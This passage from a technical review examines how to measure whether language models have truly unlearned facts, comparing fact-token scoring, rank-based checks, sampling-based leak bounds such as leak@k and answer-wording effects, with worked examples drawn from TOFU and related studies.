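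Template tokens can become unlikely even when the training doesn't target them. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) applied NPO only to the words they wanted the model to forget. The loss on the general words rose anyway, and model utility fell by 74 per cent. They stabilised the general words by adding an ordinary training loss on them. A drop in the full-answer score may therefore come partly from the phrasing becoming less likely, even if the unlearning method targeted only the words to be forgotten.

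### Why the later tokens of a name are easy

Scoring only the fact tokens is an incomplete correction, because names and titles often span several tokens and teacher forcing makes the later ones easier to predict. The program supplies "Copen" before it reads the probability of "hagen", and almost any language model can finish the word, whether or not it knows where the person was born. Cai and colleagues therefore give "hagen" as an example of a normal token, their term for a template token.

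Xu and colleagues found that, in their Stephen King questions, the change concentrated on the first token of each knowledge span and left the later tokens largely unaffected. They therefore define the association a model should forget by the model's predictions at the first fact token, which determines the answer.

Averaging over the whole answer can hide a large drop in the first token's probability. If unlearning has reduced the probability of "C" to 0.01 but "open" and "hagen" remain at 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.21, although the model would write "Copenhagen" at that point only about 1 per cent of the time. For an eight-token name whose first token has probability 0.01 and whose other tokens each have probability 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.54, but the probability of the full name is only 0.7 per cent.

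If only the first token is scored, a high probability for "C" may not indicate Copenhagen, because "C" could also begin Cairo or Chicago. Some later tokens are also hard to predict. A model without the training data has no particular reason to continue "Basil" with "Mahfouz", though it could guess much of "Al-Kuwaiti" from the birthplace in the question.

The product of the token probabilities over the whole name works in both cases, because it is the probability that the model writes the full name after the opening.

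### Three ways to change the score

The remedies are to score only the fact tokens, to give them more weight, or to take the lowest token probability in the answer. For the two models at the start of this section, they give:

| Score | Phrasing suppressed, fact intact | Phrasing intact, fact gone |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 tokens, equal weight | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Fact tokens only | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Fact tokens with five times the weight | 0.21 | 0.10 |
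| Lowest token probability | 0.05 | 0.01 |

#### Fact tokens only

This score is the same geometric mean as before, taken over the fact tokens alone. It separates the two models best, but someone has to label the tokens. It also doesn't show whether the model can still write a sentence, so the template score is worth reporting next to it as a measure of damage.

In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, a score on the fact tokens reveals a failure to forget that TOFU's forget-quality test misses. On the task of forgetting 1 per cent of TOFU, a token-weighted variant of NPO called TNPO left the informative tokens at 0.971, slightly above their 0.953 before unlearning. The model therefore still gave the facts almost the same probability as before. TNPO nevertheless passed the forget-quality test on truth ratios, which has little power to detect a difference here because the task has only 40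 questions.

The fact-token score also shows when unlearning goes too far. On the 5 per cent task, gradient ascent lowered the score on the informative tokens to 0.309, below the retrained model's 0.384. A method that selected nouns for unlearning left it at 0.486.

#### Weighting the tokens

A weighted score multiplies each log-probability by a weight $w_i$:

$$s_w=\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\ln p_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right).$$

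Giving each of the two fact tokens five times the weight of any other token makes them half of the total weight and puts the example models in the right order. Weighting also lets doubtful tokens count partially, so a researcher doesn't have to either keep or drop them. But the choice of weights is arbitrary, and scores from papers that use different weights can't be compared. Weights computed from the model's own predictions also change during unlearning, so a researcher should compute them once, on the original model, and keep them fixed.

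Researchers have used token selection and weighting more in training than in evaluation. *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) tests both on TOFU, giving each token an importance score and then either training on only the top-scoring tokens or weighting every token by its score. With gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, a measure of how easily the forgotten answers can still be extracted was 0.163 when training used whole answers, 0.092 with weighting and 0.072 with selection.

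Selecting the top 20 per cent of tokens worked best. At 10 per cent the method missed some of the knowledge, and at 60 per cent it behaved much like training on the whole answer. The method needs an extra forward pass for each example, and Wu and Zhou warn that its settings may need retuning for other data.

#### Taking the minimum

Finding the lowest token probability in an answer doesn't require labelling which tokens carry the fact, and there is some reason to expect that the lowest-probability token will be one of them. According to *SHRED* (2026), a model that has memorised a text gives relatively low probability to its uncommon names, dates and events, and higher probability to punctuation and common phrases. The paper uses this difference to choose what to unlearn, not to score the result.

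The pattern may not hold after unlearning. In the case Yoon and colleagues describe, the least likely token would probably belong to the template, so using the minimum would mistake damaged phrasing for forgetting. In the table, the minimum is 0.05 for a model that still gives each fact token a probability of 0.90. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a token with an unusually low probability.

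A safer version finds the tokens that were least likely under the original model and tracks the likelihood at those positions during unlearning. This may still miss tokens that carry the fact, because *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* found that the model predicts some informative tokens with high confidence. A low minimum is best treated as a reason to inspect the answer token by token.

### Choosing the fact tokens

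Each way of choosing fact tokens makes characteristic mistakes. The simplest is to ask another language model. Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 separate unwanted words from general ones. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to list the key concepts in each example, but for a different purpose, to check how much meaning survived after the researchers altered the forget data. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion object that such labels are expensive at scale and raise privacy concerns. Using another company's model would mean sending it any personal records that the unlearning is meant to erase.

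Zhou and colleagues also tried DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words. They hid one word of the answer at a time and asked the model to fill it in from the question and the remaining words. They labelled the word general if the model predicted it and unwanted if it didn't. This method needs no outside service, but it would mislabel easily guessed facts as general and unusual phrasing as unwanted.

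Grammar-based tools select nouns or the names of people, places and organisations, even when these repeat information from the question. In the answer "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired", only the genre is new, but *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* found that these tools often highlight "author" or the author's name as well.

That mistake can undo the benefit of fact-token scoring. Suppose the tool marks five tokens of the copied name, each with probability 0.99, along with two genre tokens, each with probability 0.01. The score is then 0.27, whereas the genre tokens alone would give 0.01. Excluding words that also appear in the question would prevent most of these errors.

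The tools can also miss the fact. A name recogniser may skip "Optometrist" because it is an occupation, not a name. If the remaining marked tokens are easy to predict, the score stays high even if the model has forgotten the fact. Xu and colleagues, who use a name recogniser and then correct its output, list the extraction step as a limitation.

Another approach is to look for tokens that depend on the question. Wu and Zhou score each answer token mainly by how much its log-probability changes when the nouns in the question are masked. They add a smaller contribution from the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They acknowledge that the scores are less precise when a text expresses the fact without nouns. Masking probably also flags words copied from the question, since "Montenegro" becomes much harder to predict once it is masked there.

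Cai and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the question and replacing the person's photograph, which is the evidence for the fact, with nine photographs of unrelated people. They average the model's predictions over the nine, then treat tokens that remain almost certain as phrasing and tokens with high entropy as key tokens. A text benchmark could use a retrained model in the same way, but such a model can guess some facts, which would make them look partly like phrasing.

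Yüce and colleagues compared several automatic methods with the labels from Zhou and colleagues. They measured the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen fact token above a randomly chosen template token in the same answer, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Method of ranking tokens | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| High confidence in the reference token | 33% |
| Comparisons between auxiliary models, and a log-probability mask | 54–63% |
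| Low confidence in the reference token, entropy, or nouns | 67–68% |
| Scores learned during unlearning | 75% |

A small component produces the learned scores by searching for tokens the model can forget without doing worse on the retain set. Even these scores put one pair in four in the wrong order. The theory of Yüce and colleagues depends on a clean division between fact and structure, which they concede may hold only approximately in natural language.

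The ranking of methods changes with the annotations. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* used a different set of annotations for TOFU and found that entropy beat every other method it tested by at least 0.06 on the same kind of measure. In the comparison by Yüce and colleagues, entropy scored about the same as nouns and low confidence.

For evaluation, labels made by people or a language model are still better where privacy allows. The forget set in the 10 per cent TOFU task has 400 answers, few enough for a person to check. Researchers should finalize the labels before unlearning and publish them with the scores, because a different choice of tokens can change the result as much as a different unlearning method.

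## When the answer is unlikely but still the model's first choice

Even a score restricted to the fact tokens measures only their probability, while the text a user reads can depend on their rank. Greedy decoding takes the top-ranked token at each step, whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.1. A token above 0.5 always ranks first, because all the other tokens together have less than 0.5. Below 0.5, its rank depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens.

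The same reasoning applies to a whole answer. If the sequence probability is above 0.5, every token in the answer must also be above 0.5, so greedy decoding prints the answer. This guarantee requires a normalised answer probability above 0.933 for a 10-token answer and above 0.983 for a 40-token answer. At almost any lower score, greedy decoding may or may not print the answer.

### Likelihood and output can disagree

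| | Greedy output right | Greedy output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | The model has kept the answer | The model has kept the answer, but a likelier token diverts the reply |
| **Low likelihood** | The score has dropped, but the user still gets the answer | The model has forgotten the answer, or unlearning has damaged it |

Maini and colleagues defend the probability score because it detects what they call the "illusion of forgetting", in which a model outputs a wrong answer but still assigns high probability to the correct one. They also describe the opposite case, in which the correct answer becomes less probable but remains more probable than any other output. ROUGE then stays high while the probability score falls.

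The paper's evidence that the two measures can diverge is a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned 5 per cent of TOFU by gradient difference. On questions about real authors, its ROUGE score fell but its probability score did not. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper's main definition of the probability score for those questions is the correct answer's share of the total probability of all the options, which can hold steady even if every option becomes less likely. The refusal-trained Llama that Yu and colleagues tested is a clearer case, because its old answers still scored 0.79 by the ordinary formula.

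### A score of 0.10 for an answer the model always prints

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and at each position the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.10 and each of 90 other tokens 0.01. The normalised answer probability is 0.10, lower than the 0.124 of the retrained Llama in Yu and colleagues' table. The sequence probability is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. Greedy decoding still produces the answer every time, because the correct token is ten times as likely as any other at each position, even though the model seems to have forgotten the answer by either measure.

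The printed answer need not be the most probable reply. If another candidate for the first token is followed by nine almost certain tokens, that reply has a probability of about 0.01, a hundred million times that of the answer. Greedy decoding never produces it, because it compares only single tokens.

Suppose a ten-token answer has nine tokens with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.45, and one alternative token has the remaining 0.55 at that position. The score is 0.91 and the sequence probability is 0.41. Greedy decoding never produces this answer, but sampling from the model's distribution would produce it about two times in five.

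In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) found a real near miss of this kind in Pythia 12B, an open language model. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compared its continuation with the next 50. The correct token ranked first at 49 positions and second at the 37th, so greedy decoding diverged from the passage there. When they sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2 per cent chance of reproducing all 50 tokens, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of about 0.96 per token.

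### Temperature and repeated sampling

Deployed chatbots usually sample their replies, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. At 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. For the answer with ten tokens at 0.10, squaring gives each correct token a weight of 0.01 and its 90 rivals a combined weight of 0.009. The probability of each correct token therefore rises to $0.01/0.019$, or about 0.53, and the probability of the whole answer rises from one in ten billion to about one in 600.

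In the near miss, lowering the temperature instead makes the token less likely. Its probability falls from 0.45 to 0.40 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.27 at 0.2, as the probability of the only other candidate rises.

Some programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-$k$ sampling with $k = 40$ would keep the correct token and 39 of its 90 rivals, raising the correct token's probability from 0.10 to 0.20. The ten-token answer would then be about 1,250 times more likely. The usual likelihood score is computed at temperature 1 over the full vocabulary, and a deployed product may use neither setting.

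#### How many samples it takes

Let $p_z$ be the probability that one sample reproduces the answer exactly. A sample misses with probability $1-p_z$, and $n$ independent samples all miss with probability $(1-p_z)^n$. To see the answer at least once with probability $p$, a user therefore needs

$$1-(1-p_z)^n= p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)},$$

rounded up to a whole number.

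When the sequence probability is 1.5 per cent, a 95 per cent chance of sampling the answer at least once requires $n = 199$ draws, and an even chance requires 46. The earlier examples of 40 tokens at 0.90 and 4 tokens at 0.35 both have a sequence probability of about 1.5 per cent, so each requires about 200 draws for a 95 per cent chance.

For the ten-token answer, the number of draws depends almost entirely on the temperature:

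| Temperature | Each correct token | Whole answer | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 1 in 2.5 million | 7.3 million |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1 in 613 | 1,836 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 1 |

One teacher-forced pass is enough to compute $p_z$ for a fixed string without sampling, provided that the program applies the temperature and any cut-off to each distribution before multiplying the token probabilities. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the observed frequencies matched the computed values.

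Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use the same calculation to find which parts of a book a model has memorised. They count a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1 per cent, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 87.1 per cent per token. At that threshold, a user would see the exact passage about once in a thousand attempts, but Cooper and colleagues add that deterministic decoding can often extract a nearly identical version in one try.

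#### Greedy decoding errs in both directions

Hayes and colleagues also compared greedy decoding with sampling on 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens for 1.3 per cent of the emails. Sampling with unlimited attempts reproduced them for 9.04 per cent. The 12-billion-parameter model had a wider gap, from 3.07 to 16.07 per cent.

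With few attempts, greedy decoding reproduced more emails than sampling. When the researchers required an even chance of success, sampling from the smaller model needed more than 17 attempts per email to match the greedy rate. By the formula, an even chance in 17 attempts requires a sequence probability of about 4 per cent, so some emails that greedy decoding reproduced must have been less likely than that. Every token in those emails was the model's first choice, even though the full text was improbable. These cases are milder than the invented answer at 0.10, because a 50-token text with a 4 per cent sequence probability still averages 0.94 per token.

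With unlimited attempts, a model might eventually print anything by luck. To test this, the researchers repeated the measurement on emails from outside the training data. Even when they required only a 10 per cent chance of success, the model reproduced practically none of these emails until it had more than 50,000 attempts. Exact matches of 50 tokens are therefore good evidence of memorisation. A correct short answer, such as a genre, is weaker evidence because a model can guess it.

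### Checks based on rank

The forward pass that produces the likelihood score also gives the rank of every answer token, so checking ranks takes almost no extra computation. Another reason to use ranks, according to Qiu and colleagues, is that they are spread more evenly than probabilities, which differ enormously from token to token and make averages unstable. Their survey nevertheless lists only six papers that score unlearning by rank.

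#### The capped rank score

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, study how to make models forget email addresses, web addresses and social security numbers. They argue that pushing a secret token out of first place is not enough, because repeated sampling from the top few tokens may still produce it. Their score for a token of rank $r$ is

$$\text{Score@}k=\begin{cases} r/k & \text{if } r<k,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

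High values mean forgetting, the reverse of the likelihood score. The two rarest tokens of each secret are its targets, and the secret's score is the higher of their two scores. An attacker needs every token, so one well-hidden token is enough to protect the secret.

In the answer with ten tokens, each with probability 0.10, every token has rank 1. With $k$ at 100, the score is 0.01. This is close to the minimum, which correctly indicates that the answer is still the model's first choice. The paper's table gives 0.00 for models before unlearning, probably because the code counts ranks from zero.

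A token's rank does not determine how often the model samples it. A token in second place with a probability of one in a million scores 0.02, which suggests it is well remembered, but a user would almost never see it at temperature 1. In a flatter distribution, a token in 100th place can have a probability of 0.005. It scores 1, which indicates complete forgetting, but sampling picks it about once in 200 draws at that position.

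A method can also optimise this score directly, as gradient ascent does with likelihood. REVS edits parts of the network until the target token falls to a chosen rank. On social security numbers in Llama-3-8B, it scored 98.9 per cent, against 38.8 for a version of NPO, but the NPO training did not optimise rank. On email addresses, REVS scored 59.7 per cent. Three of the six rival methods scored higher but did more damage to the model's memory of other addresses.

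#### Exact memorisation and extraction strength

Exact memorisation is the share of answer tokens that rank first under teacher forcing. Extraction strength measures how little of the answer the model needs as a prompt before greedy decoding completes the rest exactly. If $k_{\min}$ is the smallest number of opening tokens that suffices, then

$$\text{EM}=\frac{\text{answer tokens ranked first}}{n},\qquad \text{ES}=1-\frac{k_{\min}}{n}.$$

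*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) traces exact memorisation to Tirumala and colleagues (2022) and extraction strength to Carlini and colleagues (2021). Both measures need only the token ranks from one forward pass. Greedy decoding can complete the answer from a given point only if every later token ranks first, so $k_{\min}$ is the position of the last token that doesn't rank first.

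The formula for extraction strength that Wang and colleagues and Dorna and colleagues print leaves one token out of both the prompt and the completion. A reader can't tell from it whether the count starts at zero or one, which changes the result for a ten-token answer by 0.1. Counting the tokens supplied, as above, gives these results for the two invented answers:

| Measure | Ten tokens at 0.10, all ranked first | Nine tokens at 0.99, one at 0.45 and ranked second |
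|---|---|---|
| Normalised answer probability | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Sequence probability | 1 in 10 billion | 0.41 |
| Greedy decoding prints the answer | Yes | No |
| Capped rank score, $k=100$, all tokens as targets | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Exact memorisation | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Extraction strength | 1.00 | 0.90 if the weak token comes first, 0 if it comes last |

Extraction strength depends heavily on where in the answer a token stops being the model's first choice. If unlearning only makes the model rank a comma above the final full stop, extraction strength falls from 1 to 0, although the model still generates every word of the answer.

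This sensitivity helps when the fact comes at the end, as it often does in TOFU. In the 12-token Montenegro answer, for example, the last two tokens name the genre. If the model keeps the phrasing but neither genre token ranks first, extraction strength is 0, but exact memorisation is still 0.83 because template tokens dominate it, as they do the likelihood score. If only the genre tokens rank first, both measures give 0.17, even though the model would supply the genre once given the start of the sentence. Fact tokens therefore need to be separated from template tokens when using ranks, just as when using probabilities.

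Wang and colleagues recommend extraction strength after comparing five measures under four kinds of interference: prompts that try to get round the unlearning, reading answers out of the model's inner layers, brief retraining, and random changes to 5 per cent of the tokens. They scored unlearned models before and after each interference and checked whether the two sets of scores were correlated. Extraction strength was the most robust overall, and ROUGE was the least robust under retraining. A measure can do well on this test by ordering models consistently, which doesn't prove that it detects knowledge. But Dorna and colleagues found both extraction strength and exact memorisation more accurate than plain probability on models whose knowledge they controlled.

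### Bounding the chance of a leak

All of these checks concern a single string. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, introduced judging unlearned models by many sampled replies. They draw $n$ replies to a question, score each by how much of the forgotten answer it reveals, and compute an upper limit on the probability that the next reply leaks.

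For yes-or-no marks they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion. If none of the $n$ replies leaks, the 95 per cent limit is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is the sampling formula solved for $p_z$. One clean reply therefore rules out only leak rates above 95 per cent, while 200 rule out rates above about 1.5 per cent and 1,024 rule out rates above 0.3 per cent.

Graded scores such as ROUGE give a looser limit. For these, Scholten and colleagues take the share of replies that score above a chosen threshold and add a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of replies and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. With 1,024 replies and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the margin is 3.8 percentage points, so the limit is at least that high even if no reply crosses the threshold.

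They first tested a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted a reply as a leak if it contained the keyword that answers the question. With greedy decoding, the model appeared to have lost the information, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38 per cent of the questions, the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10 per cent, though the observed rate may have been below that.

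One experiment on TOFU tested Phi-1.5 with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set. It drew 1,024 replies to one question and compared models whose greedy replies had identical ROUGE scores. The scores of the sampled replies were distributed quite differently across these models, and NPO in particular had a considerable risk of high-scoring replies. This detailed comparison covers a single question, so it shows that greedy scores can hide such differences but not how common they are.

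Averaging over sampled replies can also hide leaked answers. For gradient ascent and gradient difference, the mean ROUGE of the sampled replies matched the greedy score, but individual replies varied widely. The researchers therefore propose adding twice the standard deviation to the mean. A model that reveals the full answer in one reply out of five and none of it in the others then scores 1.0, while a model whose replies all score 0.2 stays at 0.2, although both have the same mean.

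They address this by penalising entropy on the forget set, so that the model concentrates its probability on a few replies and sampled replies rarely differ from the greedy one. This made leaks rarer in their tests.

### The most revealing of many replies

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, ask what a persistent user would eventually see. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing reply among $k$ samples:

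$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big].$$

If each reply either leaks or doesn't, and leaks with probability $p$, this equals $1-(1-p)^k$, as in the sampling formula. But $p$ is now the probability that a reply gives the fact in any wording, while $p_z$ is the probability of one exact string.

To estimate leak@$k$, Reisizadeh and colleagues draw 200 replies per question and calculate the share of all possible sets of $k$ replies that contain at least one leak. In the TOFU experiment, they use an entailment model to check whether a reply implies the reference answer, because word overlap can be misleading. When a model wrongly answered that Carmen Montenegro writes fantasy, its ROUGE score was still 0.8.

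They applied several unlearning methods to a one-billion-parameter Llama to make it forget 10 per cent of TOFU, then sampled at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens. BLUR-NPO in the table is a version of NPO that treats forgetting and retaining as two nested optimisation problems.

| Model | Greedy reply | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
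| Retrained | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.295 | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |

After NPO, greedy decoding leaked the answer to 19 per cent of the questions, but for about three quarters of all the questions, at least one of 128 samples could be expected to leak it. With the entropy penalty that Scholten and colleagues proposed, leakage here was slightly higher than with plain NPO.

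The NPO model's average leak rate was 20.5 per cent with sampling and 19.0 per cent with greedy decoding, so a single sample per question would have added little. The averages were close because two opposite differences nearly cancelled out. On the 81 per cent of questions where the greedy reply was safe, sampled replies leaked 10.7 per cent of the time, and greedy decoding missed these leaks. On the other 19 per cent, where the greedy reply leaked, sampled replies leaked only 62.4 per cent of the time, so greedy decoding overstated how consistently the model leaked.

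The leaks were also unevenly distributed across questions. If every question had the NPO model's average 0.206 chance of leaking per sample, practically all would leak within 128 samples. The actual share was 0.745, so some questions leaked often and others hardly ever.

#### Why one correct token can be enough

For a news article about driving tests, the forgotten answer was a fee of £45.50. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 500 replies from an unlearned model and found two that contained it. In those replies, the "4" after the pound sign had an average probability of 0.18. Once sampling had picked the opening digits, the remaining digits became much more likely, and the final "0" had a probability of 0.86. Greedy decoding had never reached that point. Two replies are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern matches the near miss, in which one token prevents an otherwise well-remembered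 answer from appearing.

Sampling settings affect whether an unlikely answer token can be drawn. Top-$p$ sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough to reach a total probability of $p$. With $p$ at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant however many replies the researchers drew, even at temperature 1, probably because the top token's probability often exceeded 0.2, which excluded every other token. With $p$ at 1, leakage rose with the number of samples, even at a temperature of 0.2. For the author born in Tel Aviv on 25 May 1930, the most revealing of 128 replies from the NPO model gave the invented name "Amos Golan" with the lower $p$ and the correct name, "Moshe Ben-David", with the higher $p$.

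#### The retrained model also leaks

The retrained model never saw the facts, yet its leakage reached 0.622 with 128 samples. A model can guess the answers to many TOFU questions in enough attempts, and the entailment test can also accept a wrong reply. With 200 replies per question, a single accepted reply gives that question a leak@128 of 0.64. A high value at large $k$ is therefore weak evidence of remaining knowledge unless it exceeds the retrained model's value. NPO exceeds it by 0.12, while BLUR-NPO falls below it.

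The entailment test may also reject correct replies. Before unlearning, the model's greedy replies passed it on only 34.3 per cent of the questions, though this small model may instead have learned many answers imperfectly. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, found the same rise with repeated sampling.

The choice of $k$ can also change which method looks better. LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO with one sample (0.049 against 0.109) but more with 128 (0.602 against 0.552).

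Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy called RULE, which is unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method of the same name. It samples replies from the model during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. Combined with gradient difference, it reduced leak@128 to 0.041. RULE selects these replies with the same kind of automatic test that the evaluation uses, so part of the improvement may be specific to that test. The score is also far below the retrained model's 0.622, which suggests that the training suppressed even the correct guesses that a model without the data would make.

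Sampling at this scale is practical for a small model. Generating 200 replies to each of the 400 TOFU questions took 10 minutes, and scoring them took another 30. A likelihood score still takes much less compute, but the extra compute is a poor reason to rely on one greedy reply in a final evaluation.

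## Choosing the wording of the reference answer

Sampled replies can state a fact in any wording, but a likelihood score covers only the string that the researcher supplies. Most facts have many correct strings. "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", "She writes historical fiction" and "Historical novels, mostly" all answer the same question, and TOFU scores only the long one. If $G$ is the set of complete answers that state the fact, the model states it in reply to a question $q$ with probability

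$$P(\text{fact}\mid q)=\sum_{y\in G}P(y\mid q).$$

The sequence probability of the reference answer is one term of this sum. Unlearning can reduce that term while the others grow, or reduce the others without changing it. Changing the question's wording also shifts the likelihood, as *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports for models unlearned with SimNPO, so the question has to stay fixed when comparing answer wordings.

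### Correct answers compete for probability

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes the problem for multiple-choice tests. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. People pick the whirlpool bath. A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option, and this may leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A.".

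They correct for this by dividing the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a short generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:". This is the lift described earlier, with a lead-in added to make the right kind of answer more likely. With the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, to 66.7 per cent, from 61.0 with raw probability and 57.4 with the per-token score. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right continuation of a text, the corrected score was less accurate than the per-token score, at 53.5 per cent against 77.2.

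Better accuracy doesn't prove that competition between wordings was the cause, so Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, calculated an upper limit on that competition. Synonyms of the options can have, at most, the probability left over after the options' own probabilities are added up. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath".

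They then reduced the competition directly by listing the options in the prompt and adding worked examples. For models trained to follow instructions and given two examples, competition could have affected no more than 5 per cent of the predictions. But accuracy did not always improve. For OPT 30B and the GPT-3 model "curie", which were trained only to predict text, listing the options moved much more probability onto them, yet accuracy fell substantially. The prompt showed these models which strings were permitted but did not make them better at picking the right one.

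Different wordings of an answer also compete for probability in unlearning tests, but the remedies used for multiple-choice tests don't carry over. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt would reveal what the model is supposed to have forgotten. Dividing the answer's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in corrects for a wording that was always rare, such as "U.S. of A.", but it can't restore probability that unlearning has moved to another wording. The same competition that makes a model look less capable on a multiple-choice test makes an unlearning method look more effective.

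The bound that Wiegreffe and colleagues use also shows that a low score for one wording barely limits the probability of the others. If a 20-token answer has a normalised probability of 0.98, its sequence probability is 0.67, so all other replies together have at most 0.33. If unlearning lowers the normalised probability to 0.06, the sequence probability is practically zero, and the other correct wordings could together have anywhere from none to nearly all of the probability.

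The finding on accuracy is also a reason to be careful about answer format, because a change in a model's answering style can move probability between strings without any change in the information it has learned. A model that learns to start its answers with "She" instead of the author's full name will score lower on every reference answer that starts with the name.

### The trained wording falls and the fact remains

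*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this on TOFU. The researchers used NPO to make a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 forget 10 per cent of the authors in TOFU, including Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose reference answer is "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." The normalised probability of this answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the ROUGE score of the model's reply fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But when asked which language she writes in, the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English."

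English is an easy guess, so this reply alone doesn't show that the model retained anything about Hsiao. But it shows that a model can score 0.06 and still answer correctly under greedy decoding. The tokens in the reference answer lose both their probability and their top rank here, so checking their ranks could also miss the leak.

#### How the probability moves

Li and colleagues call the mechanism the squeezing effect, a term they take from earlier research on fine-tuning. A model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Lowering one probability therefore has to raise others. Which ones rise depends on the gradient. If gradient ascent works against token $y$ with step size $\eta$, and $\pi_v$ is the current probability of token $v$, the logits change by

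$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,\big(\pi_v-\mathbf{1}[v=y]\big),$$

where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. The target's logit falls by $\eta(1-\pi_y)$. Every other logit rises in proportion to that token's own probability, so the likeliest alternative gets the largest push.

Suppose the answer can start with three tokens, and training works against "Hsiao" with a step size of 5:

| | "Hsiao" | "She" | "The" |
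|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| After 1 step | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| After 2 steps | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| After 3 steps | 0.002 | 0.991 | 0.007 |

"She" ends up with almost all the probability that "Hsiao" lost. "The" gains a little at first and finishes below its starting value. A real network doesn't follow this pattern as neatly, because its logits share weights and an update for one answer also changes others, but the direct effect of the update has this form.

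Once the reply starts with "She", each later token follows a prefix that did not appear in training. Gradient ascent and NPO directly lower the probability of "English" after "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in", but they affect its probability after "She mainly writes in" only through the shared weights.

Squeezing can also remove the fact. When training lowers the probability of "English" itself, the next most likely token is probably another language, so the probability moves to a wrong answer. Squeezing preserves the fact when the probability moves to a different phrasing before the model reaches the fact token, and a reference answer with a long opening has many positions where this can happen.

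#### The measurements

A single reply could be a fluke, so Li and colleagues looked for the pattern across the 10 per cent task. They used beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at once, to collect different answers from the model before unlearning. They sorted these answers by probability into the top 20 per cent, the next 40 and the bottom 40, and had a language model judge how close each was in meaning to the original. The most probable answers were the closest. The NPO model's replies were nearly as close as the top group and closer than the middle group, while a retrained model's replies were considerably further away.

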